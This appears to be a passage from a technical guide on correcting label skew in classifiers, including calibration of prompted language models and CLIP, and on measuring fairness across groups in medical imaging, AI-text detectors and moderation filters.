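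Measuring the model's error on labelled source data is another check that needs no target labels. In the high-speed test on uneven streams, the average error on undamaged photographs reached 76.4% without SCALAR, compared with about 17% after slow adaptation. A sharp rise in source error is a good reason to stop adapting, although a low source error doesn't show that the model works on the target.

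The team should set a stopping rule in advance. For example, it could stop if the effective number of classes falls by a tenth, if any class loses half of its predictions, or if source accuracy drops by two points. The right limits depend on the task. A fall in the effective number of classes can be correct if the original model spread its predictions too widely, so before deciding whether to resume, the team should label some of the inputs whose predicted class changed. If it resumes, it should ideally use a lower learning rate.

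**The team should keep the original model.** Tent changes few parameters, so storing their original values takes very little space. The team can keep using the original model's predictions until the adapted model has done better on the labelled held-out sample, and switch back as soon as the stopping rule applies. It should also return to the original model before adapting to a new scanner or hospital, so that a skew learned at one site doesn't carry over to the next.

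## Prompted language models and zero-shot image classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had a final layer trained on labelled examples of the task. Many teams now skip that training. They ask a language model to choose between labels such as "positive" and "negative", perhaps after a few worked examples in the prompt, or they give CLIP a list of class names and it picks the one that best fits each image. Classification without any examples is called zero-shot. A zero-shot classifier has no training class shares for the task, so the Bayes' rule correction, which divides by those shares, can't be applied. There is usually no labelled source data for measuring a confusion matrix either. The model can still strongly prefer one label, because it learned something about each label's text in pre-training.

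### How a label gains an advantage

A language model scores a label by the probability that the label's text follows the prompt, so anything that changes this probability can change the prediction. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* reviews earlier findings that models tend to favour words that were common in their pre-training text, the label that most examples in the prompt carry, and the label of the last example. The usual vocabulary of a field may also make one label more likely, whatever the text means.

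Even the arrangement of a prompt affects a model's predictions. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models from seven providers to rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, after showing them 25 rated examples. They then rearranged the prompt without changing its meaning and counted how many ratings changed.

| Change to the prompt | Ratings that changed, lowest to highest model |
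|---|---|
| Number the classes in reverse | 8.5–19.5% |
| Put the same examples in another order | 10.0–33.0% |
| Move half or all of the examples after the review | 13.5–61.5% |

In the last two rows, a review is counted if any of several arrangements changed its rating, which makes the figures look worse than those in the first row. Changed ratings also don't necessarily produce a skew, because rises and falls can cancel out. But one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost 26 points of accuracy when the examples came after the review.

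### Collapse caused by the label words

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (October 2026) isolates the effect of the label words. It covers five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 generate text from left to right. LLaDA, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-Instruct and the separately trained iLLaDA are diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several passes. The study tested 20 pairs of label words, with up to 30 examples in the prompt and 200 queries per condition, half from each class. For ten of the pairs, it used the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so a favourable review might be labelled "kind" or "wet".

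The table gives the share of queries that each model answered with the first word of the pair after eight examples alternating between the classes. The correct share is 50%.

| Label words | LLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 90% | 50% | 91% | 88% |
| kind / cruel | 100% | 100% | 48% | 99% | 100% |
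| safe / unsafe | 35% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| easy / hard | 97% | 47% | 96% | 60% | 52% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 47% | 48% | 59% | 48% |

Only the labels "strong" and "weak" worked in all five models. Few teams would label film reviews "circle" and "square", so the study doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice, and larger models may behave differently. The second row is more worrying because "positive" and "negative" are the obvious labels for film reviews, and four of the five models answered "positive" about nine times in ten.

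#### A preference that exists before the examples

To trace the preferences, the study removed the examples and compared the probabilities of the two words at the answer position. Across all conditions, 45 combinations of model and label pair collapsed, 33 of them to the word the model favoured without examples, compared with about 22 expected by chance. When the study also removed the query, the favoured word matched the word the model had collapsed to in 28 of the 37 cases where the comparison was possible.

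Pre-training evidently creates the preference for one word over the other, but word frequency doesn't predict which word is preferred. Where one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other in ordinary text, the more frequent word was preferred in 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance.

The other 12 cases show that examples can also create a preference. iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" without examples, but with four or more it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 conditions. The order of the examples could reverse the preference. With "ancient" and "modern", three models collapsed to "ancient" when the examples alternated, and all five collapsed to "modern" when the same examples came in two groups.

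A bias toward the majority or latest label doesn't explain all of these results. An odd number of alternating examples includes one extra positive example and ends on a positive one, so either bias should make a model lean positive. Where predictions did depend on whether the number was odd or even, the models leaned negative with odd numbers, and the study doesn't explain why.

With four labels, checking which word a model favours without examples is much less useful. In a second experiment on news topics, that word matched the collapsed answer in 144 of 435 cases (33%), compared with 25% by chance. When the labels were "north", "south", "east" and "west", all three LLaDA-family models collapsed to "west" in every condition with at least 12 examples.

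#### Checking for collapse

A team that can read the model's probabilities can use the log-odds of the two labels as a warning. For a query x and labels A and B, this is

s(x) = log P(A|x) − log P(B|x)

The study flagged a condition when s was above 3 or below −3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Across 1,502 conditions, 92.5% of flagged conditions had collapsed, and the flag identified 84.7% of all collapses. The flag requires one pass through the model per query and no labels.

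The team should read some of the model's raw answers before attributing an imbalance to the model, because the program that records the answers may have caused it. LLaDA, for example, splits "ancient" into two tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), "an" and "cient". A program that checked only the first token recorded no "ancient" answers in a condition where the model answered "ancient" all 200 times.

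### Why an average over domains can mislead

A prompted model can also have opposite skews on different kinds of input. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested language models on logs from a supercomputer (BGL), a file system (HDFS), a computing cluster (Thunderbird) and a cloud platform (OpenStack). It took 150 incidents of five log lines each from every source, half of them anomalous, and asked the models whether each incident was an anomaly.

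Without examples, Mistral-Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, called 99.3% of the incidents anomalous on BGL, 98.7% on HDFS and 100% on OpenStack. Its accuracy on these three was between 50.0% and 50.7%, although its F1 scores looked moderate, as they do for any constant "positive" answer. Two larger or newer models looked much better on average:

| Logs | Llama 3.1 70B, predicted anomalous | Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted anomalous |
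|---|---|---|
| BGL | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Thunderbird | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| HDFS | 39.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenStack | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| All four | 57.2% | 51.8% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the pooled rate is within 2 points of the true 50%. Monitoring only this rate would reveal no problem, and the bound from known class shares would show only that the error rate is at least 1.8%, which is too low to be useful. Applied to each source separately, the same bound gives error rates of at least 42.0%, 36.0%, 38.7% and 32.0%, or 37.2% on average. A team therefore has to compare predicted and true shares within each domain, and should treat any new customer, site or log format as a new domain until the team has checked it.

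Both models predicted too many anomalies on BGL and Thunderbird and too few on HDFS and OpenStack. Patel and colleagues suggest that the logs may determine the direction of the skew, but the logs can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Small predicted too many anomalies on HDFS and OpenStack. The prompt also affects the skew. When the team put two fixed examples before every query, Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-14B both predicted too few anomalies on HDFS and OpenStack, in the worst case 1.6%.

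HDFS is also a hard test because its labels describe whole blocks of data. A block's log lines may be far apart, so five consecutive lines may not contain the evidence for its label. Some of the errors on HDFS are probably unrelated to a preference for one label.

### Contextual and batch calibration

The two best-known corrections for prompted models both subtract a reference c from the log-odds and predict label A when

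s(x) − c > 0

They differ in how they choose c. Contextual calibration shows the model the same prompt and examples with a query that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. If W_A and W_B are the average probabilities of the two labels on such queries, then

c = log(W_A / W_B)

Batch calibration uses the average log-odds over a batch of n real queries:

c = (1/n) Σ s(x_i)

With more than two labels, each method subtracts a separate reference value from each label's log-probability. Either way, the result is a class offset like those in the section on correcting predictions without changing the weights.

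Suppose a model labels four film reviews, and on an empty query it gives "positive" three times the probability of "negative". Contextual calibration then subtracts log 3, or about 1.1, from each review's log-odds of "positive". If those log-odds average 2.2, batch calibration subtracts 2.2 instead.

| Review | True label | Log-odds of "positive" | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration |
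|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | Positive | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Negative | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.8 | −0.3 | −1.4 |

The uncorrected model classifies every review as positive. Contextual calibration changes only the last prediction, because the empty query captures only half of the model's bias toward the positive label. Batch calibration classifies all four reviews correctly.

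It does so because half the reviews really are positive. If the next batch held four favourable reviews with log-odds of 3.5, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.4, the average would be 3.0, and batch calibration would label the last two negative. The method removes any lean the reviews share, whether it comes from the model's bias or from a real change in class frequencies. Using a reference from an earlier batch with known, evenly split classes would avoid this, as long as the prompt and the kind of input stayed the same.

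#### Two studies with opposite results

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* tests the two corrections and counts a condition as rebalanced when the share of the first label returns to between 20% and 80%. Patel and colleagues also test both corrections, and they count a configuration as degenerate when its predicted share of anomalies is below 15% or above 85%.

| Test | Before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
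|---|---|---|---|
| Label words, two labels | 45 collapsed | 16 rebalanced | 45 rebalanced, 36 with accuracy restored |
| Label words, four labels | 894 collapsed | 49 repaired | 824 repaired |
| Logs, no examples | 5 of 8 degenerate | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Logs, two fixed examples | 6 of 8 degenerate | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Logs, retrieved examples | 0 of 8 degenerate | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Logs, total | 11 of 24 degenerate | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

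Contextual calibration removes only the preference that shows on an empty query, and part of the preference may depend on having a real one, which would explain the weak results. The label-word study measured this among its most severe collapses by dividing the log-odds on empty queries by the average log-odds on real ones. When the ratio was below 0.55, contextual calibration failed in all 18 attempts. When the ratio was 0.8 or more, it worked in four out of five. In the worked example the ratio is 0.5. Wang and colleagues also found no benefit. On an 8-billion-parameter model, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and made the ratings slightly more sensitive to the order of the labels.

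The results for batch calibration are harder to reconcile. Predictions on logs remained lopsided after the correction, and this can't be explained by the models processing film reviews well but logs poorly. Unless many scores are tied, some offset always splits a batch in half, even if the scores are pure noise. Poor processing of the input could explain low accuracy after the correction. It probably does explain the nine label-word conditions that batch calibration rebalanced without restoring accuracy, since their centred scores carried no information about the query.

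The fault must therefore lie in the reference, probably for one of two reasons. First, the average may be far from the batch median. If 90 incidents have log-odds of +1 and ten have −9, the average is exactly zero, so batch calibration changes nothing and the model still classifies 90% of them as anomalous. Subtracting the median would avoid this. Second, the batch may have mixed domains. If one log source has average log-odds of +3 and another has −3, the pooled average is again zero, and both sources keep their skew. Patel and colleagues don't state which inputs formed a batch, so we can't tell from the published results which problem occurred.

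The label-word study also used near-ideal batches, each with 200 queries on one task, one prompt and evenly split classes. These results suggest that batch calibration works very well when a single offset is the problem and the batch matches the method's assumptions, while the log results show the risk of using it without checking either condition. A team can plot the log-odds for each domain in a few minutes before choosing a reference.

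### Why retrieved examples helped

On the logs, adding labelled examples to the prompt reduced the imbalance far more than either correction. For each incident, Patel and colleagues retrieved the three most similar labelled incidents and included them in the prompt with their true outcomes. Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-14B predicted an anomaly for between 15% and 85% of incidents in only two of eight configurations without these examples, and in seven with them.

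This is probably because the retrieved labels differ from query to query. An offset that is the same for every query can't change how the model ranks the incidents. A similar past incident with a known outcome gives the model an example of what counts as an anomaly in that kind of log. Two fixed examples can't do this for every query, and they may only push all the answers in one direction.

The published F1 scores and predicted shares for Claude Haiku 4.5 are precise enough to recover its accuracy, because each source has exactly 75 anomalies among 150 incidents:

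| Logs | Predicted anomalous, no examples | Accuracy | Predicted anomalous, with retrieval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 92.0% | 58.0% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Thunderbird | 86.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
| HDFS | 11.3% | 54.7% | 24.0% | 51.3% |
| OpenStack | 18.0% | 46.7% | 17.3% | 55.3% |
| All four | 51.8% | 55.8% | 39.2% | 72.8% |

On BGL and Thunderbird, the model found all 75 anomalies even without examples, and retrieval cut its false alarms from 63 to 10 on BGL and from 54 to 13 on Thunderbird. On the other two sources, its performance stayed close to chance. F1 improved on all four sources, as the paper reports, but on HDFS the model only flagged more incidents, and it classified five fewer of the 150 incidents correctly. In the bottom row, the overall share moved away from 50% while accuracy rose by 17 points, which is another reason not to rely on pooled rates.

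It is unclear how much the language model contributed, because the paper doesn't compare it with a simple vote among the three retrieved labels. Such a vote might do nearly as well if the same faults recur in almost the same words. The retrieval also excluded the query itself but not its near-duplicates. That exclusion suggests the store held the benchmark's own incidents, half of them anomalous. Anomalies are rare in a real archive, so the retrieved labels would mostly be "normal" and could bias the predictions toward that class. A team should test retrieval with its own archive before relying on it. Retrieval also made the prompts longer, which raised the cost of Claude Haiku 4.5 from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 incidents.

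### RBCorr and a small labelled reference

If a team can label about 100 inputs, it can avoid the main weakness of batch calibration. *RBCorr* describes a method of the same name that works in four steps:

1. Collect about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers for each answer.
2. Average the log-probability of each answer over these questions.
3. Subtract these averages from the log-probabilities for every new question.
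4. Choose the answer with the highest result.

Because the reference questions are balanced by design, the averages reflect the model's bias towards particular answers, not the class frequencies. If 90% of later questions have the answer "yes", the method won't push the predictions back towards an even split, as batch calibration would.

The paper compares the three corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with two examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy.

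| Questions | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Everyday knowledge, yes or no | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three answers | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Humanities exam, four letters | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

RBCorr usually removed the most skew of the three methods, but it didn't always raise accuracy the most. In the third row, it reduced the total variation distance from 33.3 to 11.1 percentage points, while contextual calibration reduced it only to 30.4 but raised accuracy twice as much. On the humanities exam, where the model had only a mild preference, contextual calibration made it severe, raising the distance from 12.5 to 53.4 points. All these test sets had balanced classes, which suits batch calibration, so they don't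 show RBCorr's main advantage.

The chat-tuned version of the same model had less to gain. On the reading questions, RBCorr raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 88.7%.

The averages also rarely carry over to other settings. In the paper's tests, averages taken from one setting kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in skew in 22% of the transfers to another dataset, and in 10% of the transfers to another model or another style of prompt. A team therefore has to recompute the averages whenever it edits the prompt, updates the model or adds a new kind of question. The 100 labels also give a rough first estimate of recall for each answer.

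### Labels of different lengths

Labels with more tokens tend to receive lower probabilities, because the model multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens and each is below one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that, for this reason, Llama 3.1 overused short topic labels such as "Sports" on a set of questions from Yahoo.

The standard remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens. This overcorrects some long labels. Once the model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain, and such easy tokens raise the average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore add a second step and divide by the same quantity for a query without content. They call the result normalized contextual calibration:

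score(y) = P(y|x)^(1/n) / P(y|empty)^(1/n)

Here is an invented example, in which "Sports" is one token and "Business & Finance" is three. The true topic is sports.

| | Sports | Business & Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities for the query | 0.10 | 0.08, 0.95, 0.98 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.074 |
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Geometric mean on an empty query | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Final score | 2.5 | 1.1 |

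The geometric mean alone would choose "Business & Finance" by a wide margin, but the division reverses that choice. A possible weakness is that evidence for or against long labels counts for less. In this example, the query raised the probability of the long label's first token by a third, from 0.06 to 0.08, but the cube root reduces this to a rise of 10%.

With five examples in the prompt, the method raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 54.2% to 63.5% over eight datasets. The gain was larger on a dataset of 77 types of banking request with long names such as "card delivery estimate", where F1 rose from 37.8% to 59.5%. F1 fell from 83.8% to 78.0% and from 42.3% to 38.2% on two datasets with only four or five simple labels, where the examples in the prompt could already cover every class. Applying contextual calibration to the raw products gave an average F1 of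 only 15.4%, because long labels have tiny probabilities on an empty query and dividing by them inflates the scores.

However, label length is only one cause of label preference. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, length-normalised scoring repaired none of 15 collapsed cases. "New" and "old" are one token each in all five models, yet four still collapsed to "old".

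### CLIP's preferences among class names

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, in which some things appear vastly more often than others. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao et al., 2024) counted how often the 1,000 ImageNet classes occur in several web datasets and compared the counts with CLIP's results. A class's frequency had little relation to how often CLIP predicted it, although classifiers trained on classes of unequal size tend to overpredict the common ones. Frequency was also less closely related to accuracy than in ordinary supervised models.

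Their explanation is that CLIP learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption, so each image is compared only with the captions in that batch. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 images contained about 600 of the 1,000 classes. A rare class therefore doesn't compete with all the common classes at every step. To test this, the team trained a supervised network to choose among a random subset of classes at each step. Its predictions became much less biased towards common classes, with about as little bias as a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More detailed captions and more data also helped. The controlled experiments used small datasets and one type of network, but the weak link with class frequency also appeared in the large public CLIP models.

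CLIP nevertheless gives some classes much more probability than others. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting*, averaged its probabilities over ImageNet, where every class should get 0.001. The highest class average was more than 0.002 and the lowest was less than 0.0005. They attribute this to unequal pre-training data. The evidence from Wen and colleagues makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation, and the class names may also contribute. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, observe that CLIP gives too little probability to some names, such as an aircraft model listed without its manufacturer.

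#### Adjusting the scores without labels

Zhu and colleagues estimate the preferences from unlabelled images. Let b_j be the share of class j that CLIP's outputs imply for its pre-training data, and let A_ij be the average probability that CLIP gives class i on images of class j. If CLIP were calibrated on its pre-training data, its average probability for class i there would equal b_i. Splitting that average by true class gives

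b_i = A_i1 b_1 + A_i2 b_2 + … + A_iK b_K

A team can estimate A from its own images and solve for b, without ever seeing the pre-training data. The true classes are unknown, so the method uses predicted ones:

1. Group the images by predicted class and average the probabilities in each group to get A.
2. Solve the equations for b.
3. Subtract log b_j from the score of each class j and predict again.
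4. Repeat until b stops changing.

For example, suppose CLIP assigns "cat" an average probability of 90% on images of cats and 30% on images of dogs. Then b_cat = 0.9 b_cat + 0.3 b_dog, so b_cat is three times b_dog, and the shares are 75% for "cat" and 25% for "dog". The correction raises the log-odds of "dog" by log 3, or about 1.1.

The value of b doesn't depend on how many cats and dogs the team's images contain, which is an advantage over methods that even out the predictions. But the calculation assumes that cats look the same in the team's images as in pre-training, so a new camera or heavy fog could distort the result. The initial predictions can also be badly wrong, and a class that CLIP never predicts has no group to average. After the correction, all classes are equally likely before CLIP sees an image, even if some are actually more common.

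The full method also refines how CLIP compares images with class names, and that part explicitly assumes that all classes are equally common. Together, the components beat the best earlier zero-shot method by an average of 2.6 points over ten datasets. That figure doesn't isolate the adjustment's contribution.

### When the preference might be real

Suppose CLIP classifies 1,000 holiday photographs and gives "beach" 80% of the total probability and "cave" 20%. If the photographs are evenly split, CLIP is biased toward the word "beach", and that bias should be removed. If 800 of them do show beaches, adjusting the predictions to an even split would move 300 photographs' worth of probability from the right class to the wrong one. OTTER would handle either case if the class shares were known. Without them, the correction requires an extra assumption.

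Tang and colleagues assume that images of the same class lie close together in CLIP's feature space. Their method, from November 2026, lets these clusters decide:

1. Average CLIP's original probabilities over all images to get the raw class shares, p.
2. Add a constant to each class's score until every class has the same total probability.
3. Starting from these balanced probabilities, group similar images into clusters and update each image's probabilities to fit its cluster.
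4. Average the updated probabilities to get new class shares, q.
5. If q is closer to p than to an even split, keep CLIP's original probabilities. Otherwise use the balanced ones.

Step 2 removes the skew completely, so if it reappears in step 4, it must have come from the images. The paper measures how much of it returns by

ρ = Σ (q_i − 1/K)(p_i − 1/K) / Σ (p_i − 1/K)²

and keeps the original probabilities when ρ is above one half. In the holiday example, p is 80% and 20%. If clustering moves the balanced shares to 70% and 30%, two-thirds of the skew has returned, and the method keeps it. If they move only to 55% and 45%, ρ is 0.17, and the method uses the balanced version.

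The team tested the rule in a setting where new classes arrive in stages, with names but no labels, and averaged accuracy over the stages. Always keeping the original probabilities lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on an aircraft dataset with balanced classes, and always balancing lowered it by 4.1 points on a scene dataset with classes of different sizes. The rule matched the better choice on both. On a third dataset, of human actions, it switched between the two from stage to stage and beat the better fixed choice by 0.2 points. The rule is therefore useful mainly for avoiding the wrong choice, though the published comparison covers only these three datasets.

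The rule depends on the clusters matching the classes. If a shift has pushed many images of one class into another class's cluster, as Nielen and colleagues describe for the tumour patches, clustering the images alone would reproduce the skew. The rule would then treat the model's errors as a real imbalance and leave them uncorrected. Labelling a few dozen random images from the classes that gained the most would be a more reliable check.

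## Consequences for fairness and reliability

A shift often affects only some of the people a model serves. For example, one clinic may buy a new scanner, or one community may write in a dialect that the training data barely covered. The resulting errors can look minor when averaged over all inputs but be severe for the affected group.

### A skew that the total hides

Suppose 90% of inputs come from group A and 10% from group B, and half of each group is truly positive. The scores follow the two-class model used earlier, but only group B's inputs come from the scanner that adds 1.5 to every score.

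| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 50.0% | 84.3% | 53.4% |
| Negatives wrongly flagged | 15.9% | 69.1% | 21.2% |
| Positives found | 84.1% | 99.4% | 85.7% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 84.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 65.1% | 82.2% |

The overall share of positive predictions rises by only 3.4 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs, a test at the 5% significance level would miss a change of that size about four times in ten, and a team that ignores changes below 5 points would never act on it.

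A separate histogram for group B reveals the problem quickly. The model would flag about 17 of the group's first 20 inputs. If the predictions still split evenly, 17 or more flags would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The operator needs some record of group membership, but knowing the site, scanner or language is often enough.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires the model to predict "positive" equally often in each group:

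P(predicted positive | A) = P(predicted positive | B)

Demographic parity requires a classifier to predict the positive class at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires this among people with the same true class, so both recall and the false-positive rate must be equal across groups. The example violates both criteria. The groups' positive prediction rates differ by 34 percentage points, their recalls by 15 and their false-positive rates by 53.

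*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) calls these criteria "independence" and "separation", and lists a third, "sufficiency", which requires a given prediction to imply the same outcome probabilities in every group. The example also violates sufficiency, since a positive prediction is correct 84% of the time in group A and 59% in group B.

An operator can check demographic parity from histograms of each group's predictions alone, but checking equalised odds requires labelled data from each group. Neither criterion shows which group is worse off. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" too often for group B. If "positive" means suspected fraud, the extra flags harm group B. If it means a referral for a scan, group B gets more unnecessary scans but fewer missed cases.

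#### When the true rates differ

Demographic parity is a poor target when the groups differ in how often they are truly positive. Suppose there is no new scanner, but only 20% of group B is positive. The original threshold gives both groups the same recall and false-positive rate, so equalised odds holds, yet the model flags 50% of group A and 29.5% of group B. Lowering group B's threshold until the rates match does this:

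| Group B, 20% truly positive | Predicted positive | Negatives wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as group A | 29.5% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Threshold that forces parity | 50.0% | 38.6% | 68.3% |

Parity more than doubles the rate at which the model wrongly flags group B's negatives.

The best argument for demographic parity is that the "true" rates may be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on tweets in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. A model that satisfied equalised odds against the original labels would have reproduced the annotators' mistakes. Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so it would at least expose the difference in rates. An operator who finds unequal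 rates should check how annotators labelled the data before deciding that the difference is real.

### Medical images from new hospitals

Few studies test a medical-imaging model at a new hospital and also report its errors by patient group. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 of the 78 compared performance across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

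*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) evaluates chest X-ray models on an outside dataset, CheXpert. The underdiagnosis rate differed by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.6 to 15.0) between the best-served and worst-served groups. With pretraining on synthetic images, the gap was 9.9 points (7.6 to 12.2). The intervals overlap a good deal, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

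The measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to overstate the true gap, because it compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With ten groups of 100 cases each, the gap averaged 9.2 points, and with 400 cases each it averaged 4.6. They recommend shuffling the outcomes across groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

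The groups relevant to fairness can be defined by equipment as well as demographics. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found mostly small differences by age, sex and race in a brain-scan model. The main exceptions, on two types of scan, were between scanner manufacturers, and Siemens machines dominated the pretraining data. The paper attributes this to the mix of data "rather than systematic model failure". That may be the right cause, but patients scanned on other manufacturers' machines are affected either way.

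### Detectors of AI-written text

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the study and links the errors to limited vocabulary, which makes a text easier for a language model to predict. After ChatGPT improved the word choices in the Chinese students' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

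Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector on the same essays in *Different Time, Different Language*. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans', so the gap had narrowed but was still large. The detector's scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the text was, so predictability no longer explained the gap. The two groups of writers also differ in age and task, so language background may not be the only cause.

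In Czech, the same detector flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native writers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the team's own detectors at first seemed biased against non-native writers, with a false-positive rate of 47.6% for them and 28.4% for native writers. The native writers' files contained an unusual space character, which the detector treated as a sign of human writing. After the team replaced it with ordinary spaces, the rate for native writers rose to 57.6% and the apparent bias reversed.

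The choice of detector can affect the false-positive rate more than anything about the writer. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four detectors at or near 100% share a method based on word statistics, and the team applied the same fixed threshold to all 13, so a badly placed threshold probably explains much of the variation.

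The full collection of 135,389 manuscripts included versions that native speakers had edited, so the team could vary the style while keeping the author the same. On the older manuscripts, editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. These results show that the detectors are sensitive to style, but they don't measure bias against a group because there were no native writers for comparison. One author works for the editing company.

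There is less evidence for other groups. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared Reddit posts from autism forums with posts from general forums. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic.

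The error rate also depends on which detector results a school or university counts as AI. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors rarely labeled human-written essays "AI", but the false-positive rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted.

### Safety filters on dialects and languages

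Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects, then ran the originals and the rewrites through filters that screen such requests. The table gives results for one open filter, NSFW-T. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and the share of harmful requests in the test set (48%).

| Requests written in | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | All, flagged | Balanced accuracy |
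|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 42.5% | 78.0% |
| African American Vernacular English | 88.1% | 32.4% | 59.1% | 77.9% |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 66.2% |

The two dialects have nearly identical histograms but different problems. For African American Vernacular English, recall and false alarms rose together and balanced accuracy did not change. This is consistent with the dialect adding a roughly constant amount to every score, so a higher threshold for that dialect could undo most of the harm. For Chicano English, the filter also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

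Other dialects and filters behaved differently. The same filter's false-positive rate was flat for Indian English and fell by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service erred in the opposite direction. It detected 30.0% of harmful requests written in Standard American English and 26.9% of those written in African American Vernacular English. Random typing errors that altered the text's features by the same amount did not reproduce these patterns. A model produced the dialect text, so real speakers' requests might give different rates.

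Looking at only one kind of error can be badly misleading. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages, on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech. These are selected results for Qwen3Guard, a safety model with 8 billion parameters:

| Language | Harmless, flagged | Hateful, missed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 84% |
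| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 59% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 54% |

The model barely distinguishes hateful from harmless Hindi and flags little of either. Hindi speakers therefore have the lowest false positive rate of the three groups, but this does not mean the model treats them best. Raising its sensitivity would catch more abuse but also silence more ordinary speech.

Using a larger model did not fix this problem, and it widened the gap between languages. From a small version of Qwen3Guard to a larger one, the average ROC-AUC in nine of the languages rose from 65% to 81%, but it rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. The developers built these models to screen chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech, and two of the study's three authors work for a company that builds safety systems. The results are still a good reason to report both false positives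 and false negatives for every language.

### Whether correction makes a model fairer

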